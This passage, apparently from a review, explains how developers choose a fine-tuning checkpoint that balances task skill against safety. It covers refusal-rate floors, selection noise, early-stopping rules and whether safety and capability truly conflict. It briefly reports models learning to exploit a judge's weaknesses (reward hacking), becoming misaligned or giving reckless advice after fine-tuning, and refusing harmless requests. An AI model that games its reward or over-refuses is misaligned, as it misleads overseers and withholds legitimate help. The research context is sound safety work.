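With a **safety floor**, the developer rules out every checkpoint below a minimum refusal rate and picks the one with the best task score among the rest. A floor of 95% selects step 300, while 97% would select step 200 and 90% would select step 500. Schreiber and Goldstein used a similar rule when they kept the latest checkpoint without significant misalignment, which preserved 93% of task learning on average.

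A floor suits a requirement that a better task score can't make up for. However, it ignores how far each passing checkpoint exceeds it. If step 300 had refused 99% of harmful requests and step 310 had refused 95% with a task score 0.1 points higher, the rule would choose step 310.

The developer can use a **weighted sum**, giving the refusal rate a weight of *w* and the task score a weight of 1 − *w*, and choose the checkpoint with the highest total. With equal weights, step 500 scores highest by half a point. Step 300 overtakes it once *w* exceeds 6/11, or about 55%, so a small change in the weights changes which checkpoint is chosen.

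A percentage point on one metric isn't naturally equivalent to a percentage point on another, either. Moving from step 300 to step 500 raises the task score by six points and lowers the refusal rate by five, but that five-point drop more than doubles the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, from 4% to 9%.

To find the **Pareto front**, the developer discards any checkpoint that another one matches or beats on every metric and beats on at least one. This removes step 400, because step 300 is better at the task and refuses more often. The other five remain. The method needs no weights or floor, but it doesn't choose among the remaining checkpoints. It also eliminates fewer checkpoints as metrics are added, since any checkpoint with the single best score on a metric stays. For example, step 400 would stay if truthfulness were also measured and it scored highest of the six.

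A weighted sum can fail to select some checkpoints on the Pareto front, whatever the weights. Step 200 scores higher than step 100 only if *w* is below 83%, and higher than step 300 only if *w* is above 89%, so no value of *w* selects it. A developer who wanted at least 97% refusals would need to set that rate as a minimum to select step 200.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) uses two of these approaches to build a detector that identifies the parts of a conversation responsible for unsafe behaviour. It chooses the epoch, out of 20, with the highest average of two scores, one for locating the right turns and one for locating the right words. It then sets the detector's alarm threshold to catch as many unsafe conversations as possible within a 5% limit on false alarms. Averaging makes sense for the two scores because they measure the same skill. A firm limit is easier to justify for false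 alarms because they burden the user.

### How much of a checkpoint's lead is luck?

The invented scores have no measurement error, but real ones do. Suppose a checkpoint's true refusal rate is 95% and the developer tests it on 200 harmful requests. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. Steps 200 and 300 in the table differ by one point, so a test of this size couldn't reliably tell which refuses more. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,900 requests.

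Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score makes the error worse. Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true refusal rate of 95%, with independent errors. The highest of the eight scores would on average be about 1.42 standard errors too high, or roughly 97.2% instead of 95%. The average overestimate is 1.03 standard errors with four checkpoints and 1.77 with sixteen. Saving checkpoints more often shows the curve in more detail but also creates more chances to select a checkpoint because of a lucky score.

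A developer usually tests every checkpoint on the same requests, so the errors are partly shared. If their correlation is 0.5, the overestimate of the winning checkpoint's safety falls to about 1.6 points. The shared part doesn't affect which checkpoint wins, but it can make all of them look safer or less safe than they are.

A safety floor needs a margin for the same reason. A checkpoint with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% will score 95% or more on about half of such tests. To keep its chance of passing below 5%, the developer would have to require at least 196 refusals out of 200, or 98%. Even then, if eight borderline checkpoints had independent errors, at least one would have about a 19% chance of passing.

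Choosing a checkpoint on one set of requests and reporting its result on another avoids the exaggerated score. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned language models in 75 runs, mostly on mathematics, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints from each. They then split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

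Choosing a checkpoint on separate data avoids inflating the estimate of its accuracy, but it can't improve the checkpoints available. In 60 of the mathematical runs, Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a validation set of just over 300 examples. The chosen checkpoints were 0.01 points more accurate than the final ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 used for validation, the gain was 0.09 points, again too small to distinguish from zero. The accuracy of the best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, but some of that must be noise, and much of the rest may come from early checkpoints that had not yet learned the task.

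These experiments measured task accuracy, which tends to level off near the end of a run. Choosing a checkpoint is more useful when a metric falls far below its peak, as robust accuracy does. If no metric clearly declines during a run, the final checkpoint is a reasonable default.

Adding test questions doesn't remove the variation between runs with different random seeds, which was large in Fraser and colleagues' safety tests. To find out how well a selection rule works, researchers therefore have to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoint, with several seeds and report the spread of results.

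This variation also makes Prechelt's advice less useful. He suggests finding a good stopping time, putting the validation examples back into the training set and retraining from the start for that long. Retraining this way uses all the data, but the new run may peak at a different time, so the developer would have to test the retrained model for safety again.

### What a selection rule can miss

If a checkpoint is chosen by the score that training optimises, it will usually be a late one, because that score tends to keep rising. In the medical rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, the training judge's score kept rising.

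Held-out prompts solve only part of this problem. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meanings, saves a checkpoint at every reinforcement learning step and chooses among them using newly generated questions. It fixes these questions in advance, removes any that appear in the training data and leaves the test benchmarks untouched. These steps protect well against memorisation and against picking a flattering result. But the checkpoints are scored with the training reward, so if the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, the judge may reward the same trick on the new questions.

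*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs no validation data. It ranks checkpoints by their rewards on the training examples about which the model is most uncertain. These rewards are already in the training logs, so the method takes little extra compute. The paper reports that it matches or outperforms validation-based methods. It should work best when the reward is reliable, such as when it comes from checking a mathematical answer.

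Validation loss can mislead too, even though it comes from held-out data. In Chang and colleagues' 60 math runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points less accurate than the final one. The loss measures the probability a model assigns to each word of a reference solution, but a model can reach the right answer in different words.

A developer also can't protect a property that nobody measures, such as truthfulness in a run tested only for misalignment. Refusals of harmless requests need their own test, since a model that refuses everything would meet any minimum refusal rate for harmful ones. Because there are endless possible metrics, a final check should include some that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

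The validation data may also differ too much from the data the model will be used on. For models that must work in new settings, such as unfamiliar hospitals, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* considers keeping one source of data out of training and using it only to choose the model. Developers could similarly choose a checkpoint for safety by testing on kinds of harmful requests that the safety training didn't cover.

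Stopping early can end a run before its metrics recover. In Prechelt's example, waiting until epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after epoch 45 would have lowered the validation error by only 1.1% and taken about seven times as much training. The missed improvement can be larger in language models. A short patience would have ended the eight-epoch runs in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* during their early dip, before several benchmark scores recovered.

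### A stopping rule in simulation

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating early stopping on cloud platforms where many customers share processors. The system ends a run when the run's score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other work.

The rule was tested only on simulated training curves. In the main experiment, 80% of the 200 jobs simulated reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 60% of these, the evaluation score peaked 55–75% of the way through the run and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept improving, apart from noise. The rule was given the scores but not which kind of run produced them.

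EvalStop caught 99.3% of declining runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were declining. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of declining runs, because the loss levelled off at similar times in declining and non-declining runs. Stopping every reinforcement learning run at 65% of its length caught all the declining runs, but only 57.1% of the runs it stopped were declining. EvalStop also reduced the share of computing time spent after a run's peak from 34.5% to 26.9%.

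EvalStop probably ended about 2.3% of healthy reinforcement learning runs by mistake, which is low but higher than the 1.5% the paper reports. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 64.5% for a rule that stopped every reinforcement learning job. That rate would be 100% if it counted only healthy reinforcement learning runs, so the calculation must also include other kinds of job.

The patience and the evaluation interval have to be chosen together. By default, Zhang and colleagues evaluated these runs after every 15% of training. On that schedule, a run that peaks at 60% has only two or three checks left, so a rule that required four successive falls stopped almost nothing. Requiring one fall stopped 127 jobs, though only about 96 had a real decline. When the rule required two falls, it saved 24% of the planned computing time with a check every 5% of training, but less than 1% with a check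 every 30%.

EvalStop's performance also depended on noise. At the highest noise level tested, 81% of the runs it stopped were declining, and it stopped 70% of all declining runs. It could do much worse on runs that have levelled off, which the simulation did not include. Three scores that differ only by independent noise have a one-in-six chance of coming in falling order. Over six checks on a flat curve, the chance of two falls in a row at least once is about 52%. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on records of real training runs.

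### Alternatives to choosing one checkpoint

Developers can also combine checkpoints. Weight averaging made the exact stopping point matter less in adversarial training, at least for a while, and it reduced harmful compliance in Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. A related method, interpolation, blends two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{early}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{late}}$$

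The result is the early checkpoint when λ is 0 and the late checkpoint when λ is 1. Values in between might keep most of the late model's task performance and most of the early model's safety, but nothing guarantees this. In one of Pan's experiments on catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy collapsed along a straight path between two sets of weights even though the loss barely changed. A developer who interpolates therefore has to measure every metric at each value of λ, and choosing the best value raises the same problems of noise and selection.

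Another option is to retrain with a schedule that ends near the desired point. A checkpoint from the middle of a run with a falling learning rate has missed the final low-rate steps, so it may differ from a model whose schedule ended there. *BLOCK-EM* had the reverse problem when it extended training from one epoch to several. The one-epoch runs had lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, which would have left later epochs with a rate of zero. The longer runs used a constant rate at half the original starting value, so that the first epoch would change the model by roughly the same total amount as before.

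Some developers have no checkpoints to choose from and can only change settings such as the learning rate, as Schreiber and Goldstein did when they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. Each learning rate requires a complete run, so these developers can compare far fewer candidates than if they had the checkpoints from a single run. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that companies offering fine-tuning give customers access to intermediate checkpoints and automatically check for changes in alignment during training. OpenAI's service already reports validation metrics during a run, but a customer who sees only the task loss cannot tell when safety begins to fall.

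## Does a decline within one run show that two goals conflict?

If a model loses robustness while gaining clean accuracy during one run, that does not show that the two goals conflict. Two goals conflict when, at a given level of performance, no model a developer could train does better on one without doing worse on the other. A single run passes through only a few of those models.

### Together across models, apart within runs

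Two metrics can rise together across models even if one falls as the other rises within every run. In this invented example, three models each have an early and a late checkpoint.

| Model | Early, clean / robust accuracy (%) | Late, clean / robust accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 / 50 | 83 / 44 | +1 / −6 |
| B | 85 / 54 | 86 / 48 | +1 / −6 |
| C | 88 / 58 | 89 / 52 | +1 / −6 |

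At either stage, a model with three points more clean accuracy than another has four points more robust accuracy, so the correlation across models is exactly 1. But within every run, robust accuracy falls by six points while clean accuracy rises by one. A researcher who plotted all six checkpoints without marking which run each came from would find a correlation of about 0.59 and see no sign of a trade-off.

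To see why, multiply each checkpoint's distance from the average clean accuracy by its distance from the average robust accuracy, and add up the products. The sign of this total is the sign of the correlation. The total splits into a part from differences between models and a part from changes within runs:

$$\underbrace{48}_{\text{between models}} + \underbrace{(-9)}_{\text{within runs}} = 39$$

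The models differ from one another more than they change during training, so the first part wins.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with stylised figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in both faculties, 97% to 91% in one and 33% to 20% in the other. Their overall rate was still lower, at 78% to men's 84%, because more of them applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

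In the same way, a relationship found by comparing different people can reverse within one person. Faster people tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Kievit and colleagues point out that a pattern across a group is sure to hold for its members only under very strict conditions.

Pooling data can reverse a correlation in AI research too. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compared a measure of how similarly a language model represents two languages with how well the skill of finding names in text carried over from one to the other. The correlation was positive within each of three models, ranging from 0.37 to 0.60. When the models' data were pooled, it was −0.18, because the model with by far the highest average on the similarity measure had the lowest average task score.

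Medical researchers have a standard way to separate the two kinds of association. *Longitudinal multi-omics of host–microbe dynamics in prediabetes*, a study of repeated clinic visits, used repeated-measures correlation, which gives each person a separate baseline and fits one common slope. The same method gives a correlation of −1 for the invented example, with runs in place of people and checkpoints in place of visits.

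Even a correlation of −1 wouldn't establish a conflict, because both metrics change with training time and neither has to affect the other. Model C's early checkpoint beats both of model A's checkpoints on both measures, so reaching 83% clean accuracy did not require losing robustness. If C is just a larger network, A's architecture might still face a conflict at 83%. The table doesn't show whether C itself faces a conflict, because no other checkpoint reaches 89%.

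### Wider networks and longer training

The two comparisons gave conflicting results in Rice and colleagues' experiments with networks of different widths. Doubling the width factor of their main CIFAR-10 network from 10 to 20 lowered its best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. But the wider network's robust error still rose 7.0 points from its lowest value by the end of the run, which left it less robust than the narrower network at its best.

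This looks odd beside double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as models get more complex, rises, and then falls again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, measure complexity by how many examples a training procedure *T* can fit almost perfectly:

$$\text{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \epsilon\,\}$$

"Deep Double Descent" suggests that test error can rise when the number of examples a training procedure can fit with almost no error is close to the size of the training set. At that point the model can only just fit its data, so fitting a few wrong labels distorts the rest of what it has learned. A much more complex model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage.

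Longer training raises this measure of complexity too. When image classifiers were trained for up to 4,000 epochs on data with some deliberately wrong labels, the test error of large networks fell, rose and fell again, and could end below its first low point. The test error of medium-sized networks had a single low point, so stopping early was best for them. Test performance that declines partway through a run can therefore recover without any change to the method.

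Rice and colleagues found double descent as they widened their networks, with the final models improving again beyond a width factor of 5. But longer training made the networks less robust at every width. Width and training time both add complexity but had opposite effects, so double descent doesn't explain robust overfitting. Error also rose before the networks could fit their altered training images, which is earlier than the usual account of double descent predicts.

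Their standard runs lasted 200 epochs, so a much later recovery remains possible, but it would be unwise to count on one. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

### What finished models can reveal

Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 of "safetywashing", in which developers present progress in general capability as safety progress. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The table gives some of their results, scored so that higher is safer. For the two image benchmarks, the capability score is ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

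| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifies naturally difficult photographs | 97.9 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common falsehoods | 81.2 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resists altered photographs | −41.8 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

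Correlations across models are a poor guide to what happens during a run. More capable chat models do better on TruthfulQA, but the models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned got worse on it as they improved in mathematics. Conversely, adversarially trained models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less robust to PGD, but clean and robust accuracy both fell in the two ImageNet runs by Rice and colleagues.

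Two researchers studying the same models could also disagree about whether safety trades off against capability because they used different benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, which is meant to detect bias, ranked them more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests.

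Some apparent trade-offs result from small samples. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared a test of recognising harmless agent behaviour with a test of avoiding harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looks like a substantial trade-off, but +0.02 across 18.

Chance can easily produce the first result. When two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation across *n* models has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models. In the audit, a quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation for 18 models is also uncertain, since it ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company's models are left out.

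Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 on capability and 0.11 on safety. But these are still finished models with different training, so the comparison can't show what any of them gained or lost during its own run.

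### Testing the cause of a decline

To find the cause of a decline, researchers have to change something about the run and check whether the decline still occurs. They can conclude that the goals conflict only after ruling out overfitting, forgetting and over-optimisation, so one positive result in the right-hand column isn't enough.

| Change to the run | What it checks for | Result that would point to a real conflict |
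|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new seeds | Chance | The decline recurs at about the same task score |
| Add training data | Overfitting | The decline persists, and safety falls on training examples too |
| Change the schedule | Poor settings | Every schedule gives similar safety at the same task score |
| Replay old data | Forgetting | Every mixture that keeps the model safe lowers the best achievable task score |
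| Replace the proxy | Over-optimisation | Trusted measures of the two goals still move apart |

Repeating the run with new seeds comes first because the other comparisons depend on knowing how much runs vary. In *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains agents in a simulator, one method's safety score dipped at step 70, then reached its best value at step 90. A run that ended at step 70 would have suggested a decline. The evaluation had only 32 tasks and every run used the same seed, so the curves show variation during training but not between runs.

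Researchers can often do a first check for overfitting without adding data, by measuring safety on the training examples. In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while its robustness on test images declines, which would be unexpected if the decline came from a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Adding enough generated images to the training data also removed the decline on CIFAR-10.

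A fair test of the schedule compares checkpoints with equal task scores, not equal numbers of steps. None of the 29 schedules for training on risky financial advice clearly improved alignment at a similar loss, which is what we would expect if the goals conflicted. Joshi and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where some settings taught the new task equally well with much less forgetting.

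Tests of replay should also include harmless requests, and the results may depend on when the model first learned to be safe. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning, which raised both safety and general usefulness in all the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models tested. Reducing the share of safety data in fine-tuning made models without this added stage less safe, but the safety of the mid-trained models stayed stable. These results are evidence against a general conflict between safety and usefulness, although averages over many benchmarks could hide a conflict on particular tasks.

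In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy and gold rewards represented the same preferences, so they diverged because the proxy measured one goal badly, not because two goals conflicted. To test for a conflict, researchers need a separate trusted score for each goal as well as a better proxy. If both scores rise when they train with the better proxy, the old proxy caused the decline.

The gradients offer a more local test. If *c* is the cosine similarity between the task gradient *g* and the safety gradient *s*, a small step of size η in the direction

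$$-\left(\frac{g}{\|g\|} + \frac{s}{\|s\|}\right)$$

changes the task loss by about −η‖g‖(1 + c) and the safety loss by about −η‖s‖(1 + c). Both losses fall unless *c* is exactly −1. So if neither gradient is zero and they don't point in exactly opposite directions, some small change to the weights improves both. Researchers would have to compute the gradients on data outside the training set, since overfitting can hide a problem on the training examples. Exactly opposite gradients would show a conflict only near the current weights, and a better model might exist elsewhere.

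### The case that some conflicts are real

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, in a simple classification problem, better training can't remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

A simplified example gives the idea. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes using two clues. The first is right 90% of the time, and an attacker can't change it. The second is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can reverse it. A classifier that follows the first clue has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy. To do better on clean inputs, it must sometimes follow the second clue when the two disagree. If it does so with probability *q*, then

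$$\text{clean} = 90 + 10q \qquad\qquad \text{robust} = 90 - 90q$$

in percent. Every extra point of clean accuracy costs nine points of robust accuracy. More data wouldn't help, because the classifier already knows exactly how reliable each clue is.

The conflict arises because the attacker can make inputs from the two classes look identical. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reviews proofs of such trade-offs for linear regression and binary classification, which hold for any training algorithm. It also cites work showing no inherent conflict when the classes are well separated, as photographs of cats and dogs probably are at the usual attack limits. Even with well-separated classes, a network may need to be impractically large to be both accurate and robust, as Li and Li proved for some data.

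Two goals are more likely to conflict if one gets worse as soon as the other improves than if the decline comes late in training. If a model learns most of a task before it becomes unsafe, an earlier checkpoint shows that it can do most of the task and still be safe. In a few of the insecure-code runs, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task, so no checkpoint was both truthful and good at the task. Sometimes the task itself creates the conflict. A model that learns to give reckless medical advice can't also give truthful advice on the same questions, however well the developer sets up the run.

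There is also evidence of a trade-off in AI agents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how safety and helpfulness changed from each starting model under a range of training configurations. The two changes were strongly negatively correlated (R² = 0.77), and no trained agent was both safe and helpful, even when training rewarded both. Measuring changes from the starting model avoids the problem with pooled comparisons. But the paper tested only four starting models, none near the state of the art, and a strategy that is both safe and helpful may exist even though training didn't find one.

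Finding the same decline in several models also doesn't prove that two goals conflict. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trained several models to be safer by making them more confident in their responses. In all of them, mathematical ability rose at first and then declined, with the best balance around steps 20 to 30. The paper calls this a fundamental property of confidence-based training. That may be right, but every run used that kind of training, so the decline could come from the method rather than from a conflict between safety and mathematics.

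### The case that most declines are artefacts

A limit on what models can achieve explains a decline within a run only if the run has come close to that limit. The main CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues was far from it. Later researchers, using generated images and a different set-up, beat that run's best checkpoint by about 7 points of clean accuracy and 14 points of robust accuracy, even though they measured robust accuracy under a stronger attack.

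Splitting up the error shows how differently two declines can come about. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, write robust error as clean error plus boundary error. The second part counts inputs that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. Applied to two of the runs by Rice and colleagues, this gives:

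| Run | Rise in robust error (points) | From clean error | From boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8.2 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet, l-2 | 31.8 | 23.1 | 8.7 |

On ImageNet, most of the lost robustness came from mistakes on unaltered photographs. A conflict between robustness and clean accuracy can't explain that loss, because clean accuracy fell too. On CIFAR-10, the breakdown of errors looks more like a trade-off, even though extra data can remove the decline in robustness.

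Fine-tuning can also reduce safety temporarily. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on five harmless datasets for five epochs, with four combinations of settings each. Harmful responses generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common, while task accuracy mostly kept rising. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and one smaller model was safer. Only the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, gave more harmful responses on average.

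That recovery is evidence that the two goals don't conflict at the level of performance those models reached. But harmfulness stayed high or kept rising after the first epoch in the runs by Fraser and colleagues, so recovery isn't universal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the choice of safety benchmark and judge could change the conclusion.

Some of the measured harm came from scoring errors. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model often answered dangerous requests with a single letter. The judge model marked many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter provides no dangerous help.
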